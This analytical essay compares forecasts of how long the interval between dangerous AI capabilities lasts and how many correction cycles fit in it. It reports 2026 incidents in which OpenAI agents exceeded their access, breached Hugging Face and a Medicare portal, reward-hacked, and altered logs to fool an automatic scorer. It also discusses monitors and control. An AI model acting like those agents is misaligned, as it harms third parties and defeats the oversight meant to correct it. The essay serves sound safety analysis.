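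It is weakest in the middle. An AI company that automates its own research doesn't have to wait for hospitals or factories to change, because it is its own first customer and its staff can adopt a new tool the same day. OpenAI's agents went from less running time than its researchers to three times as much in under three months, far faster than factories adopted electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that AI trained inside one company still has to learn how the outside world works, much as Newman argued with his example of honking cars. That would slow the spread from research skill to everything else, but it wouldn't prevent the research itself from speeding up.

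Another reply is that factories took decades to reorganise partly because managers had to work out the new layouts and pass on what they learned, whereas a very capable AI might design the layout itself and copy its experience to every site. Governments afraid of losing a race might also drop the rules that would otherwise slow the AI down, as they do in AI 2027. Both replies assume an AI far beyond those of 2026, so they bear more on what could happen after superintelligence than on how soon it will come.

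In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint essay with Kokotajlo, Lifland and others. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until "strong AGI" existed, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it in the near future. Much of their disagreement about whether the gap could last decades is therefore about whether today's methods will soon produce strong AGI.

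## Comparing the estimates on one scale

Estimates for parts of the interval range from about one year to fifty. Few of them start and end at the same milestones, so the forecasters disagree less than this range suggests.

| Source | Date | From | To | Median gap | Range | Assumes no deliberate slowdown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, AI 2027 story | April 2025 | Dangerous hacking | Self-sustaining robot workforce | 3 to 4 years (a single story) | None | Yes, in the racing ending |
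| Kokotajlo and Lifland | April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | 13 months | 3 months to over 70 years (80% interval) | Yes, and no growth in training compute |
| AI Futures Project, model with Lifland's settings | December 2025 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | About 5 years | 26% chance of under 1 year, 43% of under 3 | The model leaves slowdowns out |
| Lifland on AXRP | Early 2026 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | 2 years | 20% chance of more than about 10 years | Unclear |
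| Lifland on AXRP | Early 2026 | Automated coder | Top-expert-level AI | 1.25 years | None given | Unclear |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Top-expert-level AI | Under 1 year if both arrive in 2027 | 35 to 65% chance of the end point before 2028 | Yes |
| Metaculus | October 2026 | Weakly general AI | Superintelligence | 28 months | 8.5 to 117 months (quartiles) | No |
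| LEAP experts | May 2026 | Eight-hour software tasks | General AI, mainly non-physical work | 20 years (one median minus another) | None given | No |
| AI Impacts survey | October 2023 | AI better at every task | AI vastly better at all professions | About 19 years (from a fitted curve) | 10% chance of under 2 years, 60% of under 30 | No |
| Cotra | 2026 | Date of forecast | Self-sustaining robot workforce | About 10 years | None given | Not stated |
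| Lee | 2026 | Date of forecast | Self-sustaining robot workforce | 50 years | None given | Not stated |

The last column is hard to fill in. AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), which gives AI 2027 its date for the superhuman coder, assumes no slowdowns by governments or companies, and no pandemics, nuclear war or serious disruption to supply chains. It is unclear whether Lifland's figures from early 2026 allow for slowdowns, because the team hadn't settled the question. In August the AI Futures Project admitted that its documents had implied its forecasts allowed for slowdowns, while some of its forecasters were explicitly assuming there would be none. Metaculus' estimate of 28 months would probably be shorter if its forecasters had to assume that nobody intervenes.

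### Why median dates don't subtract

LEAP's 20 years is the difference between two median dates, and subtracting medians usually overstates a gap. For example, Lifland told AXRP that his median dates for the automated coder and top-expert-level AI were about 2032 and 2035, but his median gap was only about 1.25 years because both forecasts have long tails.

A small invented example reproduces his numbers. Suppose the automated coder arrives 2, 6 or 20 years after early 2026, with equal probability. Top-expert-level AI follows 0.5, 1.25 or 7 years later, also with equal probability and regardless of how long the coder took. The nine possible totals are then equally likely.

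| Wait for the coder | Total if the gap is 0.5 years | Total if the gap is 1.25 years | Total if the gap is 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2.5 | 3.25 | 9 |
| 6 years | 6.5 | 7.25 | 13 |
| 20 years | 20.5 | 21.25 | 27 |

The median wait is 6 years, which puts the coder in 2032, and the median gap is 1.25 years. These add up to 7.25 years, but the median total is 9 years, or 2035. Five of the nine totals are above 7.25 years and only three are below it. The two median dates are therefore three years apart, although the median gap is 1.25 years.

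The 7-year gap causes this. A long gap can raise the total above 7.25 years even when the coder comes early, but a short gap can't bring it below 7.25 when the coder comes late, because no gap is shorter than zero. If the longest gap were 2 years, it would be as far above the median gap as the shortest is below it, so the median total would be 7.25 and subtraction would work.

Averages do add up. In the example, the average total equals the average wait plus the average gap of 2.9 years. But forecasters seldom give averages for AI milestones, because a few outcomes in the next century would dominate them.

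The tails are long partly because Lifland expects growth in chips and research staff to slow a lot in the 2030s. If AI companies haven't built an automated coder by then, each further year would bring less progress than a year does now. The AI Futures Project noted that a forecaster who sees slow progress may become less certain about the date, because the remaining probability spreads over more years. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was about 2030, but he gave a 6% chance that it would not exist even in 2050. The same skew explains the title of AI 2027. When Kokotajlo and colleagues published it, they thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later.

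The typical LEAP expert may therefore expect a gap much shorter than 20 years, but the two median dates aren't enough to work out how much shorter.

### Counting from April 2026

This problem goes away if the interval starts on a date that has already passed. For dangerous hacking, a reasonable start is April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The median length of the interval is then the median date of the end point minus April 2026.

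When converting a forecast to a common scale, we can keep either its end date or its length. Keeping the end date seems more sensible. AI 2027 has ten months between dangerous hacking and superintelligence, and dangerous hacking arrived ten months earlier than in its scenario. Keeping the length would therefore put superintelligence in February 2027, sooner than even the newest forecasts suggest. Most other developments were not ten months early. The November estimate by Lifland and colleagues put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the scenario.

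| Estimate | End point | Date | Time from April 2026 | What the conversion assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 story | Superintelligence | December 2027 | 1 year 8 months | The story's later dates hold even though hacking came early |
| Lifland and colleagues | Top-expert-level AI | Around the end of 2027 | About 1 year 8 months | The median is near the middle of their 35 to 65% range |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Superintelligence | April 2028 | 2 years | Superhuman coder in March 2027, no growth in training compute |
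| Kokotajlo's April 2026 settings | Superintelligence | June 2029 | 3 years 2 months | Automated coder in June 2028 and a one-year takeoff |
| AI 2027 story | Self-sustaining robot workforce | 2030 | About 4 years | Factories convert as fast as in the story |
| Metaculus | Superintelligence | January 2030 to early 2032 | Nearly 4 to nearly 6 years | Median start in September 2027; the earlier date if late starts go with slow takeoffs, the later one if the two are unrelated |
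| Lifland on AXRP | Superintelligence | 2036 | About 10 years | His view from early 2026 still stands |
| Cotra | Self-sustaining robot workforce | 2036 | About 10 years | Her ten years run from 2026 |
| LEAP experts | General AI | 2050 | 24 years | General AI arrives this century |
| Lee | Self-sustaining robot workforce | 2076 | 50 years | His fifty years run from 2026 |

Lifland's row is the most out of date, because in November he joined his colleagues in expecting a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

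This table omits the AI Impacts survey's 19-year estimate because it has no single start date. The survey gives two dates for human-level AI, so the 19 years could end in 2066 or 2135. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, said in November 2026 that AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months, which would be 13 to 19 months after April 2026. Christiano was describing a possibility rather than a date he thought as likely as not, so his estimate has no median.

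Forecasts that looked alike differ when measured from the same start date. Lifland's two-year takeoff and Metaculus' 28 months are nearly the same length, but counted from April 2026, Lifland's interval is about ten years and Metaculus' is four to six. Most of Lifland's interval is the wait for an automated coder, which his median forecast put about six years away. Takeoff forecasts leave out that wait, but someone worried about hacking has to count it.

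Lifland and Kokotajlo also disagreed more about the wait for an automated coder than about the takeoff. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's April update, Lifland worked out how much each of their differences mattered. Kokotajlo thought an automated coder would have to manage tasks that take a person one year, while Lifland thought it would need to manage tasks that take 125 years. Using Lifland's figure delayed the coder's forecast arrival by 14 months. Their largest difference over the takeoff was about how fast AI improves at research taste. Using Lifland's lower estimate lengthened the takeoff by nine months, from 1 year to 1.75.

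### How correlation sets the length

Forecasters usually date each capability separately. The length of the interval also depends on whether the dates move together, which separate forecasts don't show.

In this illustration with invented inputs, the arrival dates of hacking, persuasion, coding, AI research and robotics are each normally distributed, with the same mean and a standard deviation of 3 years. Each capability therefore has about a two in three chance of arriving within three years of the mean. Every pair of dates has a correlation of r. If r is 0, an early date for one capability is no reason to expect the others early, while if r is 1, all five arrive together.

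Each date can then be written as the mean plus

3 × (√r × S + √(1 − r) × E),

where S is a random influence that all five capabilities share and E is a separate one for each capability. S moves every date by the same amount, so it can't put any distance between the first and the last. Only the separate parts can do that, and their standard deviation is 3 × √(1 − r). Among five independent draws from a normal distribution, the highest and the lowest are on average 2.33 standard deviations apart. The expected time from the first capability to the last is therefore

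2.33 × 3 × √(1 − r) years.

The expected interval is 7.0 years when r is 0, 4.9 when it is 0.5, 3.1 when it is 0.8 and 1.6 when it is 0.95. Two people who give the same range of dates for every capability could therefore expect intervals that differ by more than a factor of four if they assume different values of r.

Equal means are the least realistic of these inputs. Suppose instead that the mean date for robotics is eight years after the mean date for hacking. A high correlation then makes the interval close to eight years nearly every time, instead of making it short. The chance that robotics comes less than three years after hacking (or before it) is about 12% when r is 0 and under 1% when r is 0.8. So a strong correlation between capabilities is alarming if they are about equally hard for AI, but somewhat reassuring if the last one is much harder.

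Some signs point to a strong link between progress in different capabilities, such as the language models at the top of Playground's robot ranking. The AI Futures Project assumes in its model that coding and research taste tend to improve quickly or slowly together. But the capabilities probably don't have the same mean arrival time, since AI is already far better at hacking than at physical work.

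Normal distributions also lack the long tails in Lifland's forecasts. With long tails, one capability that runs decades late can stretch the whole interval.

### Which disagreement matters most

Four disagreements explain most of the differences in the tables. Comparing estimates that differ mainly in one respect shows roughly how much each disagreement matters, though no two estimates differ in only one respect.

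The estimates differ most because of whether their end point includes physical production. In AI 2027, waiting for the robot workforce adds more than two years after superintelligence. Cotra's date for that workforce is about six years after the earlier Metaculus date for superintelligence, and Lee's is 46 years after it. Those decades matter only under a definition of catastrophe that requires robots. Mowshowitz lists six things that people may mean by an AI timeline, including the point of no return, a visible takeover and the death of everyone. Lee's estimate is mostly relevant to the last of these.

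If the interval ends at general AI or superintelligence, the largest disagreement is over whether one general ability drives all the skills. LEAP's experts and Lifland put their coding milestones only two years apart, but the experts' date for general AI is 15 years after his for top-expert-level AI. Lifland's shorter gap is more plausible if the abilities that make AI good at programming also make it good at law, management and science, while LEAP's longer gap is more plausible if each profession needs its own data and years of practice. Different views of how much AI speeds up research could also explain part of the 15 years, and the published dates don't separate the two explanations.

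Limits on computing power matter less for the medians. The AI Futures Project's estimate rose from 13 months in April 2025 to about five years in the December 2025 model, mainly because AI improves more slowly in the newer model at research taste, the skill that makes up for a shortage of chips. Some of the increase comes from the newer model's earlier start point. Computing power has a much larger effect on the tails. With no growth in training compute, the upper end of the April 2025 forecast extends past 2100.

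Deliberate slowdowns explain little of the spread in the tables, since none of these forecasters gives a separate figure for them. They could still change the real interval by more than most of the technical points in dispute. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a plan in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Counted from April 2026, that lengthens the interval from about four years to about fourteen. The project recommends this plan but doesn't predict it, so the ten extra years are a delay that governments could choose.

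The effect of a slowdown also depends on when it happens. AI can already hack well, which was the first dangerous capability, so a pause now delays only the remaining capabilities and lengthens the interval by a month for every month of delay. An earlier general pause would have delayed hacking along with the rest and might not have lengthened the interval.

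## How many chances to correct mistakes fit in the interval

A longer interval helps only if people fix something during it. One simple measure is the number of correction cycles that can be completed in the interval, where a cycle runs from noticing a fault to putting a tested fix into use. If the interval lasts G months and a cycle takes C months, the number of chances is G divided by C, rounded down because an unfinished fix usually protects nobody.

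| Cycle length | 12-month gap | 28-month gap | 60-month gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 | 9 | 20 |
| 6 months | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 24 months | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The three gaps are close in length to AI 2027's takeoff, the Metaculus median for superintelligence and the median run of the December 2025 AI Futures Model.

The table counts rounds of learning rather than faults. A company can work on twenty faults at once, but it has to wait until the end of a round to find out whether a fix worked and try a better one. With four chances, it can try a better fix after a failure up to three times.

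The table assumes that the first fault shows up on the first day, which is optimistic. If nothing visibly goes wrong for the first seven months of a 12-month gap, the remaining five months have room for one three-month cycle and no six-month cycle. The length of the gap is also very uncertain. A gap of 8.5 months, the Metaculus forecasters' lower quartile, has room for one six-month cycle, while a gap of 117 months, their upper quartile, has room for 19.

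### How long corrections took in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The timeline in OpenAI's technical report begins around 26 May, when an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about the hacking test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. After an outage on 4 July, engineers found that agents had gained control of an internal server. They made fixes on 5 and 6 July, and the tests resumed on 7 July. New unauthorised activity began the next day.

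The breach of Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents might be responsible and told Hugging Face, and on 21 July it told the public. By 23 July it had shut down the work that used this family of models, except for one version that it missed until 29 July. On 25 July it stopped all training of the model behind most of the activity.

The early July fix shows why a cycle has to include understanding and testing. Engineers went from alert to repair in about a day, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet see how significant it was that agents were communicating with one another. The repair corrected very little, and agents were misbehaving again within two days.

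Understanding why the agents attacked Hugging Face took much longer than repairing the server. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that all the evidence suggested the models were fixated on finding a solution to the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what the three learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. Their organisations, METR and Redwood Research, however, told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, that the agents could already produce answers before the attack and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's technical report, published on the same day, 26 August, still described the agents as trying to find or steal solutions.

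Six weeks after the breach, the people who had studied it most closely still didn't fully agree on what had gone wrong, and that disagreement affects what would count as a fix. Hiding the answers might stop an agent that is trying to get them, but would do little about one that is trying to deceive whoever is marking its work.

OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training on 18 August, according to Axios. Even after the fixes, a similar fault came back about two months after the breach, when a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October in response, according to its November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company wrote that its frontier training now runs with no live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. If those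 measures hold, the whole cycle took between five and six months, from late May to November.

#### A breach that nobody noticed for weeks

The Medicare case was slower at nearly every step. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI later found no evidence that it had accessed patient records.

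OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching billions of past agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw it about 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The news reached the Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator nine days after the email.

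| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | 11 to 13 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI finds out | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Delay in telling the victim | 7 days after the breach ended | 83 days |
| First technical response | OpenAI stops the hacking tests by 20 July | Services Australia confirms the flaw on 15 September, with repairs already under way |

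Services Australia confirmed the flaw in five days, including a weekend, but 83 days passed before OpenAI sent the email. OpenAI recorded the breach only after nearly two months, and told no one in Australia for another four weeks. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have handled its response better.

The noticing step can be short. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days after the intrusion ended, reports that the company detected the attack that week and analysed it largely with its own AI. An intruder in production systems is an obvious problem once somebody sees it, but a model with slightly wrong goals that does good work every day might go unnoticed for years.

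#### Audits and laws

Institutions have been slower to respond than engineers. On 10 November, the Australian government announced plans for a dedicated AI safety regulator. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that don't allow independent checks of their models or don't rapidly report cybersecurity incidents. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it ordered after the Medicare breach. These included considering criminal law reforms, possibly with a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models.

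The announcement came 144 days after the breach, and the government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. If parliament passes it late that year and the regulator needs about six months to hire staff and issue its first rules, the cycle would end in mid-2028, two years after the breach. Hiring could easily take longer. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has already asked where the government will find people able to test the models.

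The American response has been faster, but it is voluntary. AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. In December, Reuters reported that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due a month later. The deadline for hiring auditors was three months after the accord and five and a half months after the breach of Hugging Face. Correcting a mistake takes longer, because the auditors must first find a fault and the company must then fix it.

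A three-month cycle is therefore about right for a technical fault that a company notices quickly and fixes properly the first time. OpenAI needed closer to six months for the fault behind the July breach, and 24 months is a reasonable guess for a new law. If the interval began in April 2026 and superintelligence arrives in December 2027, as in the AI 2027 story, the interval is long enough for three six-month cycles but too short for a new law. OpenAI's work on the July breach has already used up one of the three cycles.

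All of these times could be shorter after a disaster. Neither breach did great damage, and governments can issue emergency orders much faster than they can pass laws. In October the Australian government took down several of its websites and urgently patched them after researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language.

### What faster AI research does to the count

Faster AI research shortens the gap more than the cycle. Suppose a six-month cycle consists of four months of technical work and two months of human steps, such as deciding whether to stop a project, telling the people affected and agreeing on new rules. Suppose also that the gap would last 60 months at today's pace. If AI speeds up all research, including safety research, the gap and the technical work shrink by the same factor, but the human steps still take two months.

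| Research speed | Gap | Cycle | Chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | 60 months | 4 + 2 = 6 months | 10 |
| 5 times as fast | 12 months | 0.8 + 2 = 2.8 months | 4 |
| 25 times as fast | 2.4 months | 0.16 + 2 = 2.16 months | 1 |

When research moves at 25 times today's pace, conversations between people take up almost the entire correction cycle. Speeding up research further would hardly shorten the cycle, but it would soon make the gap too short for even one cycle. A two-year legal cycle is already too long to fit in the gap at five times today's pace, however quickly engineers work.

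AI also advances further during human delays when research is fast. OpenAI took a week after the breach of Hugging Face ended to realise that its agents were involved. At a research speedup of 25, which AI 2027 gives for its superhuman AI researcher, that week would bring as much progress as nearly six months at the human pace.

Companies would also go through more model generations per month. If a new generation arrives every four months today, a six-month cycle spans one and a half generations. At five times the speed, a new generation would arrive about every 24 days. The 2.8-month cycle would then span three and a half generations, so the company would be using a much newer model by the time engineers had a tested fix for the old one.

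In September 2026, while OpenAI was dealing with the faults behind the July breach, it launched GPT-6 Astra, and it had GPT-6.2 Astra by the beginning of December. The model mainly responsible for the breach was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release and then locked away. Whatever OpenAI learned from the prototype was useful only if it also applied to other models.

More model generations do help with fixes that require training a new model, because a company that trains one every month doesn't have to wait long to try them.

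AI can also help notice problems. After the breach, OpenAI extended its use of AI monitors that read the agents' written reasoning and actions. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting something worrying. If the staff on call can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the default from June, when staff let a test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Even though people don't think any faster, a rule set in advance can shorten the time they take to act.

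OpenAI claims that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company made this judgement when it already knew exactly what to look for.

During a takeoff, AIs used to correct mistakes may also share the fault they are meant to fix. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander imagines AIs inventing a lie detector for AIs. It would make alignment (getting AIs to pursue the goals people intend) much easier, but people would have to either trust the AIs that built and tested it or check it themselves, which would slow the cycle to human speed again.

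A correction can also lengthen the interval by slowing research. OpenAI said in July that its stricter controls came "at the cost of research velocity". If the leading company slows down for a month, everyone gets up to an extra month for other corrections, unless a rival is close behind and doesn't slow down.

### Alexander on regulators and insiders

Alexander makes two predictions about who will be able to make corrections, one more hopeful than the other.

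The hopeful one is that hacking will force governments to act early. Once AI masters hacking, he expects intense pressure on them to confront hard questions about AI security, so some regulation may already exist by the time AI can produce biological weapons. He doesn't think the pressure will always favour caution, though. Governments would probably restrict AI models that anyone can download, but they would also be less willing to pause development while China might be building automated hackers.

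Australia's reaction is good evidence that hacking scares can prompt regulation. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor, but within five months his government had promised a regulator and new penalties.

It is less clear whether the rules would arrive in time for biological weapons. If a new law takes two years, dangerous hacking has to come at least two years before AI that can help make such weapons. AI 2027 doesn't leave that much time, because in its story a single model from late 2025 is both a good hacker and able to give substantial help to terrorists designing biological weapons. The rules would also have to cover biological risks. Independent checks of models could include tests of biological knowledge, but a duty to report cybersecurity incidents would do nothing about a model that helped someone grow a pathogen.

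Alexander's darker prediction is that if AI research accelerates as it does in AI 2027, there will be no time for a public campaign or safety legislation. The AI's safety will then depend on people inside the company, including how much its leaders care about safety, how skilled its alignment team is, and how much ordinary employees complain or rebel if the company seems reckless. (National security officials could object too, but he doubts they would.) For this reason he dislikes campaigns that urge safety-minded people to quit AI companies, though he warns that he hasn't checked this conclusion with experts. He would also like companies to publish safety cases, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe, so that hundreds of people would examine their plans instead of tens.

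The events of June and July 2026 largely fit Alexander's account. On-call staff decided not to stop the test in June, and incident response leaders missed the significance of the agents' messages in early July. But outsiders mattered more than his account suggests. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it before OpenAI knew that its own agents were involved, and Wijk and colleagues explained the agents' motives differently.

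Outsiders might help less during a takeoff. Hugging Face noticed the agents because they had broken into its servers. An AI that stayed inside its own company would give other companies nothing to detect. Alexander also expects companies to release few new models during a takeoff, because they would rather use their resources to speed up progress, so outside testers would have less to test.

The two predictions are compatible if governments pass their laws before the takeoff begins. A law that Australia introduces in 2027 could be in force in time for a takeoff in 2029, but not one in 2027. Even in 2029, an Australian regulator could fine an American company but would struggle to stop a training run in the United States.

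### Whether early lessons carry over

Counting completed cycles assumes that each is equally useful, but fixing a fault in a weak AI may not help with a much stronger one. The value of a longer gap depends heavily on whether such fixes still work in stronger AIs.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people can't count on it. Their argument has roughly three premises:

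1. People can survive a mistake with an AI that is too weak to overpower humanity, but not with one that is strong enough.
2. Nobody can test a safety method on an AI that really could win without already taking the risk that the method is supposed to remove.
3. An AI that becomes able to win has new options, so a method that worked on weaker AIs may fail.

If all three hold, the methods get only one real test, and it makes little difference whether people have completed two cycles or twenty by then. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe on the ground for years, but they can't reach it to repair it after launch, and some probes have failed for reasons that no ground test revealed.

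The claim that old methods may fail is the most debatable of the three, but there is a good reason to take it seriously. A weak AI with bad aims would have an incentive to behave like one with good aims, because people would retrain it if it didn't. Good behaviour from weak AIs is therefore poor evidence about their aims, and bad aims might show only once people could no longer control the AI.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano answered an earlier version of this argument in a 2022 essay, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He accepts that people have to get alignment right on the first try that really matters, but argues that they can learn a lot from experiments and failures beforehand. In his view, researchers can reproduce the failures they fear on a small scale and see which remedies work, much as in other fields.

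Christiano's case also rests on three assumptions. AI must improve gradually enough for weaker versions of each dangerous failure to appear first. The weak and strong versions must have the same causes, or studying one won't help with the other. And people must use the opportunity to learn from the weak versions. Christiano worries that they won't, because nothing forces a company to solve the problem before it builds a more powerful system.

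The Moon landings show that people can succeed on the first try if they have practised the parts. Apollo 11 landed at the first attempt, but two months earlier the crew of Apollo 10 had rehearsed nearly everything except the landing itself, down to about 15 kilometres above the surface. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that an AI might behave differently if it suspects it is being tested, whereas the Moon's gravity was the same in the rehearsal as in the landing.

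#### What the 2026 incidents suggest

The breach of Hugging Face is a small version of the situation that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. OpenAI's safeguards failed because a model was good enough at hacking to defeat them. Unlike in that situation, everyone survived and could study the failure.

The breach also supports Christiano's assumption that warning signs come first. OpenAI searched the records of a training run that had contributed to the prototype and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed about the same. But the more serious kind, such as sharing data they weren't supposed to share, had risen sharply as training went on. A milder form of the failure had therefore appeared before the breach, and some of OpenAI's staff had seen part of it.

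Reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high score in a way its developers never intended, is a less encouraging example. OpenAI has studied it for a decade and reports that it has patched the vast majority of the cases it has seen. It still happened in July, in a much more dangerous form. Perhaps the damage would have been worse without that work, but the work didn't produce a remedy that kept working as models improved. OpenAI expects that some cases can still slip through as its models become more capable.

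The agents also tried to hide what they had done. Forlini reports that they put a great deal of effort into altering the logs of their actions so that an automatic scorer would accept their answers. They were trying to fool the scorer, not a human investigator, but people rely on the same kind of records to notice faults. A more capable AI that altered them successfully could prevent a correction cycle from starting.

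#### Evidence that could shift the debate

A useful test would be to fix a fault in one model, predict in writing how well the fix will work on the next few generations, and then check the prediction. If fixes kept working on much more capable models without extra effort, Christiano's view would become more plausible. Yudkowsky and Soares' view would become more plausible if every generation needed a new fix, or if models behaved well only when they could detect a test.

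OpenAI has done only the easy part of this. After the breach, it built a test of how readily a model attacks systems it should leave alone. It found that this tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software of an ordinary OpenAI product. The result doesn't show whether the same instructions and software would restrain a much stronger model.

It would also help to know how often milder versions precede serious failures. METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate what motives drove the worst ones and how training produced those motives, according to The Decoder. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. With good logs, researchers could check whether a weaker version came before each serious failure. Serious failures with no weaker version before them would be evidence against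 Christiano's view.

None of this can fully settle the question. Ten generations of successful fixes would be compatible with Yudkowsky and Soares' argument, because none of those models could have overpowered humanity. Christiano expects failures along the way, so a few wouldn't refute him.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the answer. Suppose each cycle has an even chance of producing a method that works on the AIs people can safely test. Let q be the chance that such a method also works on an AI that could win, and N the number of cycles. If the methods all carry over or all fail together, the chance of having one that works when it matters is

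q × (1 − 0.5^N).

With six-month cycles, a 12-month gap gives two chances to correct mistakes and a 60-month gap gives ten. If q is 0.9, the longer gap raises the probability of success from about 68% to 90%. If q is 0.1, the probability rises from 7.5% to 10%. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares has little reason to expect safety from extra rounds of technical fixes, while someone who agrees with Christiano has a strong reason to want them.

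But a longer gap can also give governments time to set up regulators, require companies to report incidents, and agree on how to stop a training run. These measures can work even if safety methods don't carry over to a stronger AI, because governments can use them before anyone builds that AI. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, so on their view the most valuable corrections are legal and political ones, which also take the longest. If such an agreement took as long as the Australian law, a 12-month gap would be too short.
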